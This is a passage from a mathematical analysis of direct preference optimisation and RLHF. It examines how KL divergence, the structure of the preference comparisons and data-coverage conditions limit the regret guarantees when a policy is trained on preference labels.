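meets this condition for any $c$ from 0 up to but not including 1. All of these policies have the same DPO loss, 0.582, which is the lowest possible. Their KL divergences differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = c\log\frac{c}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)} + (1-c)\log\frac{1-c}{1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)} + 0.111\,(1-c).$$

The first two terms measure how far C's share has moved. The last term comes from preferring A to B, since a 73.1% to 26.9% split has a KL of 0.111 nats from an even split. The table gives the KL for the original example and for a variant in which the reference policy produces C one time in a million and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

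| Share of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Mean reward | KL, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C) = 0.2$ | KL, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C) = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.047 | 0.697 | 0.256 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.22 | 0.570 | 0.210 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.134 | −0.13 | 0.28 | 6.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.073 | 0.027 | −0.83 | 1.16 | 12.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.003 | −0.98 | 1.54 | 13.62 |

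In the original example, the KL reaches its minimum of about 0.09 nats near $c = 0.22$. The ideal optimum, in the first row, is further from the reference because C has a low reward. At $c = 0.9$ the mean reward has fallen from 0.2 to −0.83 while the KL has risen to 1.16 nats, although the ideal guarantee requires a gain in reward for every nat of KL. As $c$ approaches 1, the KL approaches $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C))$, which is 1.6 nats in the original example and 13.8 in the variant. The general limit $2R/\beta$ is 2 nats here, and in the variant a policy exceeds it once C's share passes about 17%.

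Raising $\beta$ brings the ratio of A to B closer to its reference value but leaves $c$ unconstrained. At $\beta = 10$, the ideal limit falls to 0.2 nats, but the loss still permits a KL of up to 1.6 nats in the original example and 13.8 nats in the variant.

Each policy with $c$ above zero is also the ideal optimum for some reward function that fits the labels perfectly. For instance, $c = 0.9$ would be the ideal optimum if C had a reward of about 4.2 instead of −1. The labels for A and B therefore fit infinitely many of the reward classes in Theorem 1, one for each possible reward of C.

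### What the comparisons fix

The same reasoning applies to any number of completions. If we draw a line between every two completions that annotators compared, the completions linked by lines form groups. A completion that nobody compared is a group of its own. The loss fixes the probability ratios inside each group but leaves each group's total probability free. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the pairs, the loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to A and B together. One further comparison, such as B with C, would determine it.

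This follows from a standard result on the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), one linear constraint on the scores is enough to identify them if the comparison graph is connected. If the graph splits into $K$ disconnected groups, the scores need $K$ constraints. DPO supplies only one, because probabilities must add up to 1, so $K-1$ numbers remain free.

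With unlimited labels and no unanimous preferences, each completion in a compared pair wins some of the time, so the direction of the wins doesn't matter here. How often each pair is compared matters only if the policy class is restricted. In the restricted class that Gopalan and colleagues study, DPO moves the parameter in the right direction if nearly all pairs compare the first completion with the second, but in the wrong direction if nearly all compare the first with the third.

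In a language model, the groups of compared completions hold almost none of the probability. A 50-token summary whose tokens each had a 40% chance has a probability of about $10^{-20}$ under the reference policy. Unlimited labels comparing two such summaries would determine the ratio of their probabilities, which total about $2\times10^{-20}$ under the reference policy, but not the probabilities of other completions. DPO also needs this freedom to be useful. A policy that changed only the probabilities of those two summaries would in practice be indistinguishable from the reference policy, because users would almost never see either summary.

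Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a lemma that makes the point precise. They fix a prompt, let the number of pairs go to infinity, and assume that some data policy $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, which need not be the reference policy, generated both completions. For each pair, the expected loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the one that the policy implies. The loss is therefore lowest only when the two probabilities agree, and this happens when

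$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If this condition holds for every pair that $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ can produce, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$ times a single constant on all completions that $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ can produce. In the example, the constant is $(1-c)/0.953$. Xiong and colleagues show that $\pi_\theta$ can assign any probabilities to the completions that $\pi^*$ can produce and $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ cannot, and still minimise the loss, as long as the probabilities of all completions sum to 1.

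*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) draws the same contrast with RLHF. The ideal optimum minimises both objectives, but a policy that matches that optimum only where there are data also minimises the DPO loss.

### Why the built-in penalty does not reach further

DPO contains a kind of regulariser, and *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) shows where it stops working. The paper splits the DPO loss for unlimited data into two parts that together have the same gradient as the original loss. The first part raises the log-probability of completions that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers that of completions that win less than half. The second part does not depend on the labels and penalises every nonzero margin.

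If the second part covers all completions, it is zero only when the policy equals the reference policy, so it constrains the whole distribution. If it is computed on a subset of the pairs, as in ordinary DPO, it depends only on the margins in that subset and therefore has the weakness that Jiang and colleagues found in DPO and IPO.

Guo and colleagues also prove that if one could compute the full regulariser and an optimum exists, all completions without labels would have the same ratio of trained to reference probability. The ratio would be higher for labelled completions that win more than they lose, and lower for those that lose more. In the example, if the regulariser weights completions by their reference probabilities and has a coefficient of 1, C's share is about 17%. The share is now determined, but it is still far from the ideal 4.7% because the labels contain no information about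 C's reward. No regulariser can supply that information, so it can only keep the policy near the reference for completions without labels.

### What a separate reward model rules out

RLHF starts from the same labels, so it may have the same problem. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) compares two sets of policies. The first contains every policy that results from fitting a reward model to the preference data and then optimising it exactly with the KL penalty. The second contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same data. The paper proves that the second set contains the first. The optimal policy for a learned reward $r$ has the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and substituting this into the DPO loss cancels $Z$ and gives the reward model's loss. If the reward model minimises that loss, the resulting policy therefore minimises the DPO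 loss.

The formula for the optimal KL-regularized policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each completion by a finite factor, so a completion with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its finite reward. The DPO loss has no such factor for completions outside the preference pairs, so it doesn't hold their probability at zero. In a small synthetic test by Xu and colleagues, DPO produced a policy biased towards responses missing from the preference data, while PPO gave those responses a low probability and found the optimal policy.

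Song and colleagues object that this construction allows DPO's implicit reward to be wrong by any amount, and that it relies on deterministic preferences, which would require unbounded true rewards.

The result is also weaker for completions that the reference policy can produce. In the example, a reward model trained only on comparisons of A with B could give C any reward, and optimising that reward exactly could then give C any share between 0 and 1, so RLHF would have the same ambiguity as DPO. Limiting the learned reward narrows this range. If the reward model's outputs must lie between −1 and 1 and still fit the labels, C's share lies between 4.7% and 49.8%, and the KL is at most 0.28 nats. If C starts at one in a million, its share can rise to at most about four in a million under the same limit, whereas DPO's loss allows any share.

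Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model gave C an unbounded reward. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. RLHF's advantage here therefore depends on both bounded rewards and a KL penalty on the policy's own samples, not just on having a separate reward model.

### A small average error with an infinite KL

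Song and colleagues give a stronger negative result, which avoids both objections. They assume that the true rewards are bounded and that the pairs come from the reference policy. They also assume that DPO has learned the reward well on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat r(y) - r(y)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z$. This is more than preference labels can deliver, because they only determine rewards up to a constant for each prompt. The assumption fixes that constant too.

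Their Proposition 4.1 states that if the reference policy fails to cover some completion, a policy can satisfy this assumption and still have $J(\pi) = -\infty$. The proof uses three completions, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Start from the ideal optimum, which gives the third completion zero probability.
2. Lower the implicit rewards of the first two completions by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ each. The mean squared error is now exactly $\varepsilon$.
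3. Lowering a reward by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ multiplies a completion's probability by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, so the first two probabilities no longer add up to 1.
4. The missing probability has to go to the third completion. The reference policy never produces it, so the KL is infinite.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward error of 0.01 gives the third completion 9.5% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. A smaller error reduces the share, but the KL is infinite unless the share is zero. Without the assumption about the constant, a policy with no error in its reward differences could still give the third completion 90%, as in the family $\pi_c$.

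Proposition 4.2 extends the result to IPO under a stronger assumption, that the policy exactly minimises the expected loss. In the A–B example with $\tau = 1$, the split that minimises IPO's loss is 55.8% to 44.2% instead of 73.1% to 26.9%, and the loss still doesn't determine C's share. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline methods based on comparing completions fail in the same way.

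### What remains true when no probability is zero

A language model with a softmax output gives every string a positive probability, so the condition in Proposition 4.1 never holds exactly. The KL is always finite and can't exceed the logarithm of one over the reference probability of the least likely string. The proposition therefore describes a limiting case, and how much it matters in practice depends on what happens when reference probabilities are tiny.

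Mean squared error gives little weight to errors on rare completions. If a completion has reference probability $p$ and its reward is wrong by $\Delta$, it adds only $p\,\Delta^2$ to the average. But the policy depends exponentially on the reward, so the error multiplies the completion's odds by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. An error of about $\beta\log(1/p)$ is then enough to give the completion half of all the probability.

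The table shows this for $\beta = 0.1$. All completions have the same true reward, so the ideal policy is the reference policy. The implicit reward is correct for every completion except one.

| Reference probability of the completion | Reward error that raises it to 50% | Mean squared error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | $2.1\times10^{-3}$ | 1.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.92 | $8.5\times10^{-5}$ | 3.9 |
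| 1 in a million | 1.38 | $1.9\times10^{-6}$ | 6.2 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 4.61 | $2.1\times10^{-19}$ | 22.3 |

The rarer the completion, the less its error adds to the average error and the larger the KL becomes. Supervised learning guarantees only a small average error. Small errors at every completion would rule out all of these cases. For example, if every reward were correct to within 0.01, no completion's log-ratio could differ from its ideal value by more than 0.2 nats at $\beta = 0.1$.

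The construction in Proposition 4.1 also works when probabilities are tiny. Suppose the third completion is a string of 53 tokens, each with probability 1 in 50,000, so its reference probability is about $10^{-249}$. If a policy moves 9.5% of its probability to that string, the KL is at least 54 nats, while the ideal limit for rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$ is 20 nats. The string's implicit reward is wrong by more than 50, but its effect on the mean squared error is far too small for any experiment to detect.

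The policies in these calculations can have a low loss, but the calculations don't show that gradient descent, which starts at the reference policy and changes shared parameters, would reach them.

### Unseen and off-support completions

Two kinds of gap in the data leave a completion's probability undetermined. An unseen completion appears in no training pair, but the distribution that produced the pairs may well be able to generate it. In the original example, the reference policy produces C one time in five. With two samples per prompt, C would be missing 64% of the time, and with four samples, 41%. More samples from the same distribution would eventually include it.

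An off-support completion has zero or negligible probability under the distribution that produced the pairs, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. If the reference policy produced the pairs, as in Proposition 4.1, such a completion is also extremely unlikely under that policy. Xiong and colleagues allow the pairs to come from a different policy, so a completion can be off-support in the preference data and still be likely under the reference policy. This can easily happen with a ready-made dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* notes that human-collected responses may differ from those the reference model generates.

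Moving nearly all the probability to one completion $y$ gives a KL of about $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ nats, so a policy can shift much of its probability to a completion that was already likely without a large KL. At $c = 0.9$ in the original example, the KL is only 1.16 nats, yet the policy usually gives the worst of the three answers. Measuring the KL would therefore reveal a large shift towards strings that the reference policy almost never produces, but a shift towards bad answers that it already produced fairly often could look harmless.

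### How the two directions of KL treat the missing probability

The reverse KL increases especially when the policy favors completions that are rare or absent under the reference, while the forward KL increases especially when the policy makes the reference's completions rarer. In the variant where C has a reference probability of one in a million, the policy with $c = 0.5$ has a reverse KL of 6.3 nats but a forward KL of only 0.81. If C's reference probability were zero, the reverse KL would be infinite and the forward KL would still be 0.81.

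This affects the ideal objective as well as the measurement. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that an objective with a forward KL penalty can have an optimum that the data don't identify. Suppose every completion the reference policy can produce has reward 0, and one it can't produce has reward 1. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ below 1, the best policy gives that unseen completion a probability of $1-\beta$, or 90% at $\beta = 0.1$. If its reward is 0 instead, the best probability is zero. Data from the reference policy can't distinguish these cases. With a reverse KL penalty, the best probability is zero in both cases.

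A small average reward error doesn't keep the forward KL low either. Song and colleagues construct a case with one rare completion whose reward is badly overestimated. If $\beta = 0.1$, all true rewards are equal, and the estimated reward is too high by 10 for a completion with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, the error adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. But the policy then gives that completion almost all the probability. The reverse KL is 9.2 nats, close to the maximum this completion can cause, while the forward KL is about 91 nats because the policy gives every other completion almost no probability.

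Samples from the reference policy would reveal that collapse, but not where the probability went. If half of the probability moves to off-support completions, the forward KL is the same whether those completions are excellent answers or random tokens.

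## How much data coverage a guarantee needs

The average reward error can be small even when the reward is badly wrong on completions the data distribution rarely produced, and a policy that favours those completions can then perform badly. Theorems that guarantee a good policy from a small average error therefore assume enough coverage, meaning a low enough limit on how much more probable the policy can make a completion than it was under the data distribution.

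These theorems bound the regret $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$, the amount by which a policy falls short of the ideal optimum. A bound on regret also restores the limit on KL, with some slack. If the regret is at most $\delta$, the policy scores at most $\delta$ below the reference policy, and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] + \delta}{\beta}.$$

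At $\beta = 0.1$, a regret of 0.1 loosens the ideal limit by 1 nat.

### Three coverage conditions

Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy produced the pairs. If another distribution produced them, it replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the denominators below.

Global coverage requires a finite constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

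In other words, no policy can make any completion more than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. A policy can put all its probability on the completion that is rarest under the reference policy, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is one over that completion's reference probability.

Coverage within a KL ball requires the same inequality only for policies close to the reference:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon} \quad\text{whenever}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \varepsilon.$$

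Fewer policies have to satisfy it, so $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

Single-policy coverage concerns only the policy that training should match, usually $\pi^*$. One version bounds the largest ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the average ratio instead,

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

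which is 1 for the reference policy itself. They call an algorithm robust to poor coverage if the number of labels it needs to match any given policy grows only with that policy's own $\mathcal{C}^\pi$. Such an algorithm can never end up much worse than the reference policy, because the reference policy is one of those it can match.

The table gives the constants for the example with $\beta = 1$ and completions A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The ideal limit on KL is then 2 nats, and this is the radius of the ball.

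| Condition | Constant if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C) = 0.2$ | Constant if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C) = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| All policies within 2 nats | 5 | about 179,000 |
| Ideal optimum, largest ratio | 1.74 | 1.46 |
| Ideal optimum, average ratio | 1.39 | 1.21 |

The data cover the ideal optimum well in both cases. The KL ball helps little in the second case, because a policy can give C almost 18% of the probability before its KL reaches 2 nats.

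### From a small average error to a small regret

Theorem 4.1 of Song and colleagues applies when global coverage holds and DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy. The regret of the DPO policy is then of order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Write $\hat r$ for the implicit reward and $e = r - \hat r$ for its error. The proof has four steps:

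1. Every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so the DPO policy scores at least as high as $\pi^*$ when $\hat r$ replaces $r$ in the objective. The KL terms are the same under both rewards and cancel, which leaves
$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}}\big[e(y_1) - e(y_2)\big].$$
2. An average is never larger than the root of the mean square.
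3. Both policies give each completion at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times its reference probability. Sampling both completions from the reference policy instead therefore lowers the mean square by at most a factor of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}^2$.
4. For two independent samples from the reference policy, the mean square of $e(y_1) - e(y_2)$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. The regret is therefore at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

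The proof uses only differences between reward errors, so an error shared by all completions of a prompt cancels. The theorem therefore requires only accurate relative rewards, which preference labels can provide.

The third step loses more than it has to. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to each policy separately gives a sharper bound in terms of the average ratio:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le \left(\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}} + \sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}}}\right)\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

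The data must therefore cover both the ideal optimum and the policy that training returns. The ideal optimum may have a low coefficient, as in the table, but the DPO loss doesn't limit the coefficient of the trained policy. Global coverage does, but only by limiting the coefficient of every policy.

A better proof could not remove the dependence on coverage. In the earlier example, all true rewards are equal, but the learned reward is 4.61 too high for a completion with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy gives that completion half of the total probability, so the policy's average ratio to the reference is about $2.5\times10^{19}$. The mean squared error is $2.1\times10^{-19}$, which makes the sharper bound 2.3. The actual regret is 2.2, all of it from the KL penalty.

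### The size of the constant for text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, possible ten-token answers. Their reference probabilities add up to 1, so the least likely answer has a probability of at most about $10^{-47}$, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least about $10^{47}$. It is that small only if the reference policy makes every answer equally likely. For the 53-token summaries in Song and colleagues' experiments, the constant is at least $10^{249}$.

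At $C_{\mathrm{glo}} = 10^{47}$, Theorem 4.1 guarantees a regret of 0.1 only if the mean squared error is below about $5\times10^{-97}$. Song and colleagues use a lemma in which the error on reward differences falls in inverse proportion to the number of pairs, so the guarantee would require on the order of $10^{96}$ pairs. The sharper bound still needs an error of about $10^{-49}$ if the trained policy could be any policy.

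Song and colleagues also describe global coverage as necessary, citing their example of a policy with a small average error and infinite KL. Global coverage is necessary if the guarantee must hold for every policy with a small average error. A particular DPO run can still end at a policy that the data cover well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

### What an explicit, bounded reward adds

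For RLHF, Song and colleagues also assume that the learned reward model gives every completion a reward between $-R'$ and $R'$. Their Lemma 4.1 applies the earlier KL limit to this learned reward, so the resulting policy's KL is at most $2R'/\beta$, or 20 nats with $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The limit holds however wrong the reward model is, because $R'$ bounds the model's output rather than its error.

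The lemma assumes that the policy exactly maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty, but its KL bound holds for any policy that scores at least as high on this objective as the reference policy. A PPO run that starts from the reference policy and improves the objective therefore ends with a KL of at most $2R'/\beta$. Developers can estimate the objective's reward and KL terms from the policy's own samples.

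Theorem 4.2 combines this limit with the earlier proof. Since the policy stays within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference, only policies that close to the reference need coverage, and the regret is of order $C_{2R'/\beta}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The ideal optimum must also be that close, which it is if $R'$ is at least the bound on the true reward.

Taken literally, the condition is hardly weaker than global coverage. If ten-token answers are all equally likely under the reference policy, another policy can put 19% of its probability on one arbitrary string and stay within 20 nats of the reference. $C_{20}$ is then about $2\times10^{46}$, a fifth of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. Song and colleagues note that the local constant is always finite but can be exponentially large, and they assume it is reasonably small.

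The earlier bound on each log-ratio gives a much tighter limit. No completion of any length can become more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

| Policies allowed | Largest possible ratio for ten-token answers |
|---|---|
| All policies | $10^{47}$ |
| All policies with KL up to 20 nats | $2\times10^{46}$ |
| Exact optima for rewards between −1 and 1, $\beta = 0.1$ | $4.9\times10^{8}$ |

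With the last ratio, the sharper bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 once the mean squared error falls below about $5\times10^{-12}$. That is still demanding, but the requirement no longer gets stricter as the answer gets longer.

### Bounding the reward of only one method

Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 differ because Song and colleagues assume a bounded reward model for RLHF but not for DPO. If DPO's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, also lay between $-R'$ and $R'$ for every completion, the same limit on KL would hold and Theorem 4.2 would apply to DPO unchanged. The theorems therefore distinguish bounded rewards from unbounded ones, and they don't show that an explicit reward model learns more from the same labels.

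Song and colleagues defend treating the two methods differently because developers routinely clip reward models, whereas no natural class of policies keeps the implicit reward within fixed limits. This describes the two methods fairly. A developer can clip the reward of each completion the policy samples, including completions that nobody has compared. Clipping the implicit reward would require computing $Z(x)$.

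Any network's implicit reward is bounded, but the bound grows with the length of the answer. If training can change the log-probability of each token by at most 1 nat, the log-ratio of a 53-token summary can range from −53 to 53 nats. For rewards between −1 and 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, the exact optimum keeps the log-ratio between −20 and 20 nats.

Some theoretical papers assume a bound for DPO. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) assumes that the margin stays within a fixed range for all pairs that the data distribution can produce. It treats early stopping and additional penalties as restrictions on the policy class, which makes the assumption more plausible for real training runs. But the assumption covers only completions that can appear in the data, so it doesn't limit the probability of any others. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized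 RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) likewise extends its results to DPO by assuming a bounded implicit reward.

A second assumption in the comparison favours DPO. Song and colleagues give both methods the same average reward error, although a separate reward model may generalise better than a policy's implicit reward. They suggest better generalisation as one possible reason why online RLHF still outperforms their method, which adds a sampled KL penalty to DPO.

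### Why an enforced KL limit is still weak

A policy can satisfy the KL limit and still assign most of its probability to a bad completion, even when the reward model is bounded. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and one completion has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of 1. All other completions have a true and learned reward of 0. The mean squared error is only 0.0004, but the exact RLHF optimum gives the bad completion 69% of the probability, and the mean true reward falls from about 0 to −0.69. The KL is 5.7 nats, well below the limit of 20.

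If the same completion has a reference probability of one in a million, its share rises only to 2.2%. A bounded reward therefore protects against extremely rare overrated completions, but less so against moderately rare ones. The range of reference probabilities left exposed widens exponentially as $R'/\beta$ grows. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 squares the largest possible ratio, from about $5\times10^8$ to about $2\times10^{17}$.

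The KL also understates how unreliable the learned reward is for such a policy. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and reference probabilities, so a completion that becomes thousands of times more likely adds only a few nats. In the example with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the trained policy has an average ratio of about 4,700. The sharper regret bound multiplies the reward error by the square root of that average, which gives a bound of 1.4, close to the actual regret of 1.26.

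This is central to Huang and colleagues' criticism of KL regularisation. They argue that over-optimisation happens because existing algorithms use the information in the data badly, not because the data contain too little of it. Offline reinforcement learning has a remedy called pessimism, which judges each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. A pessimistic algorithm avoids completions whose high reward rests on little evidence, and it can achieve a single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak to have this effect, so they use a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the average ratio itself.

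Song and colleagues also cite a result by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that, for linearly parameterised policies, the performance of both PPO and DPO depends on the worst coverage over all policies. They conjecture that RLHF cannot achieve a meaningful regret bound from single-policy coverage, since a bounded KL still allows exponentially large ratios, but they leave the proof to future work.

### When completions share features

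The constants for text are so large partly because every string counts as a separate case. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting where completions share features. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the prompt and completion, and the log-probability under the policy is a weighted sum of $d_P$ features plus a normalising constant. A label for one pair then gives information about every completion with similar features.

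Coverage in this setting depends on how the two completions in a pair differ. If the completions in each pair rarely differ in some combination of features, the labels give little information about that combination's weight, and the coefficient is large. Data can therefore cover an enormous number of completions if they vary along a few hundred directions.

Nika and colleagues measure the shortfall in true reward, without the KL penalty, after training on $n$ pairs. Leaving out coverage coefficients, logarithms and constants, their bounds contain these terms:

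| Source of the shortfall | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $d_P/(\beta n)$ |
| KL penalty during training | up to $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{best}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | up to $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{best}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
| True reward not linear, with error up to $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a term proportional to $\beta$ |

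Here $\pi_{\mathrm{best}}$ is the policy with the highest true reward. Whether DPO or RLHF ranks higher depends on the amount of data. If $d_R = d_P = d$, the data term is smaller for DPO once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, which is 100 pairs per feature at $\beta = 0.1$. If the policy needs ten times as many features as the reward, the threshold rises to 10,000 pairs per reward feature. Nika and colleagues note that large language models usually have fewer pairs than dimensions, which favours RLHF.

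These bounds don't reproduce the contrast between global and local coverage. Both methods have a coverage coefficient, based on reward features for RLHF and on policy features for DPO. DPO does comparatively well because of the assumptions. Nika and colleagues limit the length of the policy's weight vector to $B$ and the length of each feature vector to 1. If the reference policy belongs to the same class, every log-ratio lies between $-4B$ and $4B$, even for unseen completions. DPO's implicit reward is therefore bounded, which Song and colleagues do not assume.

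The KL penalty term reintroduces a coverage requirement. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{best}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is below 1. If the best policy always gives the same answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy must produce that answer at least once in about 22,000 samples on average. Lowering $\beta$ relaxes this requirement but increases DPO's data term. Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise for DPO is a $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a data term of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$.

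Global coverage is not sufficient if the policy class is too narrow. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues, DPO loses reward because its one-parameter policy can't represent the true preferences. The reference policy is uniform over three completions, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is only 3. But at $\beta = 1$, even the best-fitting policy in the class has a mean squared reward error of 0.5. Theorem 4.1 then gives a regret bound of 3, which is more than the gap of 2 between the best and worst rewards. The theorem still holds, but its assumption of a small reward error fails, and more data can't fix that.

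### Bounds on the forward KL

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) obtains guarantees with a weaker coverage condition by changing what they measure. The paper assumes that a target language model $\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ generates the preferences, so that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}(a\mid x)^{\gamma}}{\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}(a\mid x)^{\gamma} + \pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}(b\mid x)^{\gamma}}$$

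for some $\gamma > 0$. It then fits a policy $\hat\pi$ by maximum likelihood. The loss is the DPO loss without the reference probabilities, and it equals DPO with $\beta = \gamma$ when the reference policy is uniform. In that case the target is also the ideal optimum.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}\,\|\,\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

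where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $\lesssim$ hides constants. To define $C_\Pi$, the paper takes each policy's errors in log-probability, after subtracting their average for each prompt. Their mean square under the target may be at most $C_\Pi$ times their mean square under the data distribution. The data therefore need to cover what the target produces, but not what the fitted policy produces. $C_\Pi$ can be finite even if some probability ratio is infinite, as long as no policy in the class makes large errors there without also making errors on the data.

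The divergence in this bound is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, which can stay small even when the fitted policy $\hat\pi$ gives some probability to strings that are very unlikely under the target. If $\hat\pi$ moves 1% of its probability to a string with a target probability of $10^{-47}$, this divergence is 0.01 nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}})$ is about 1.03 nats. With a uniform reference policy, the regret equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}})$.

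*Beyond RLHF* relates the two directions of KL by assuming that every policy's log-probabilities stay within $R$ of their average under the data distribution. The conversion involves a constant exponential in $R$. For ten-token answers, at least one string has a log-probability of −108 or lower. If the average is −20, $R$ is at least 88, and $e^{88}$ is about $10^{38}$. Converting the guarantee to reverse KL therefore introduces a constant about as large as the one that made global coverage useless.

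The paper also finds an advantage for reward models that doesn't depend on bounding only one method. It analyses a version of RLHF with an added entropy term under the same boundedness assumption. Here the bound is of order

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \frac{C_{\mathcal{R}}}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of reward models and $C_{\mathcal{R}}$ the coverage constant for the policies they imply. Coverage now multiplies only the complexity of the reward models. If both coverage constants are 100, $\gamma = 1$, and the logarithms are 1,000 for policies and 100 for reward models, the bound falls from $100{,}000/n$ to $11{,}000/n$. The advantage depends on reward models being easier to learn than policies, which the paper considers plausible because judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

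Aminian and colleagues study a different use of forward KL, in which training penalises the divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. Their regret bound requires coverage of all policies within a forward-KL ball. This is almost as strong as global coverage, because a policy can put half its probability on any single string, however rare under the reference policy, and still have a forward KL of only 0.69 nats. For ten-token answers, the coverage constant is therefore at least $5\times10^{46}$ at any radius above 0.69. With a reverse-KL penalty and coverage within a reverse-KL ball, their bound falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

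## Where a neural network puts the probability it removes

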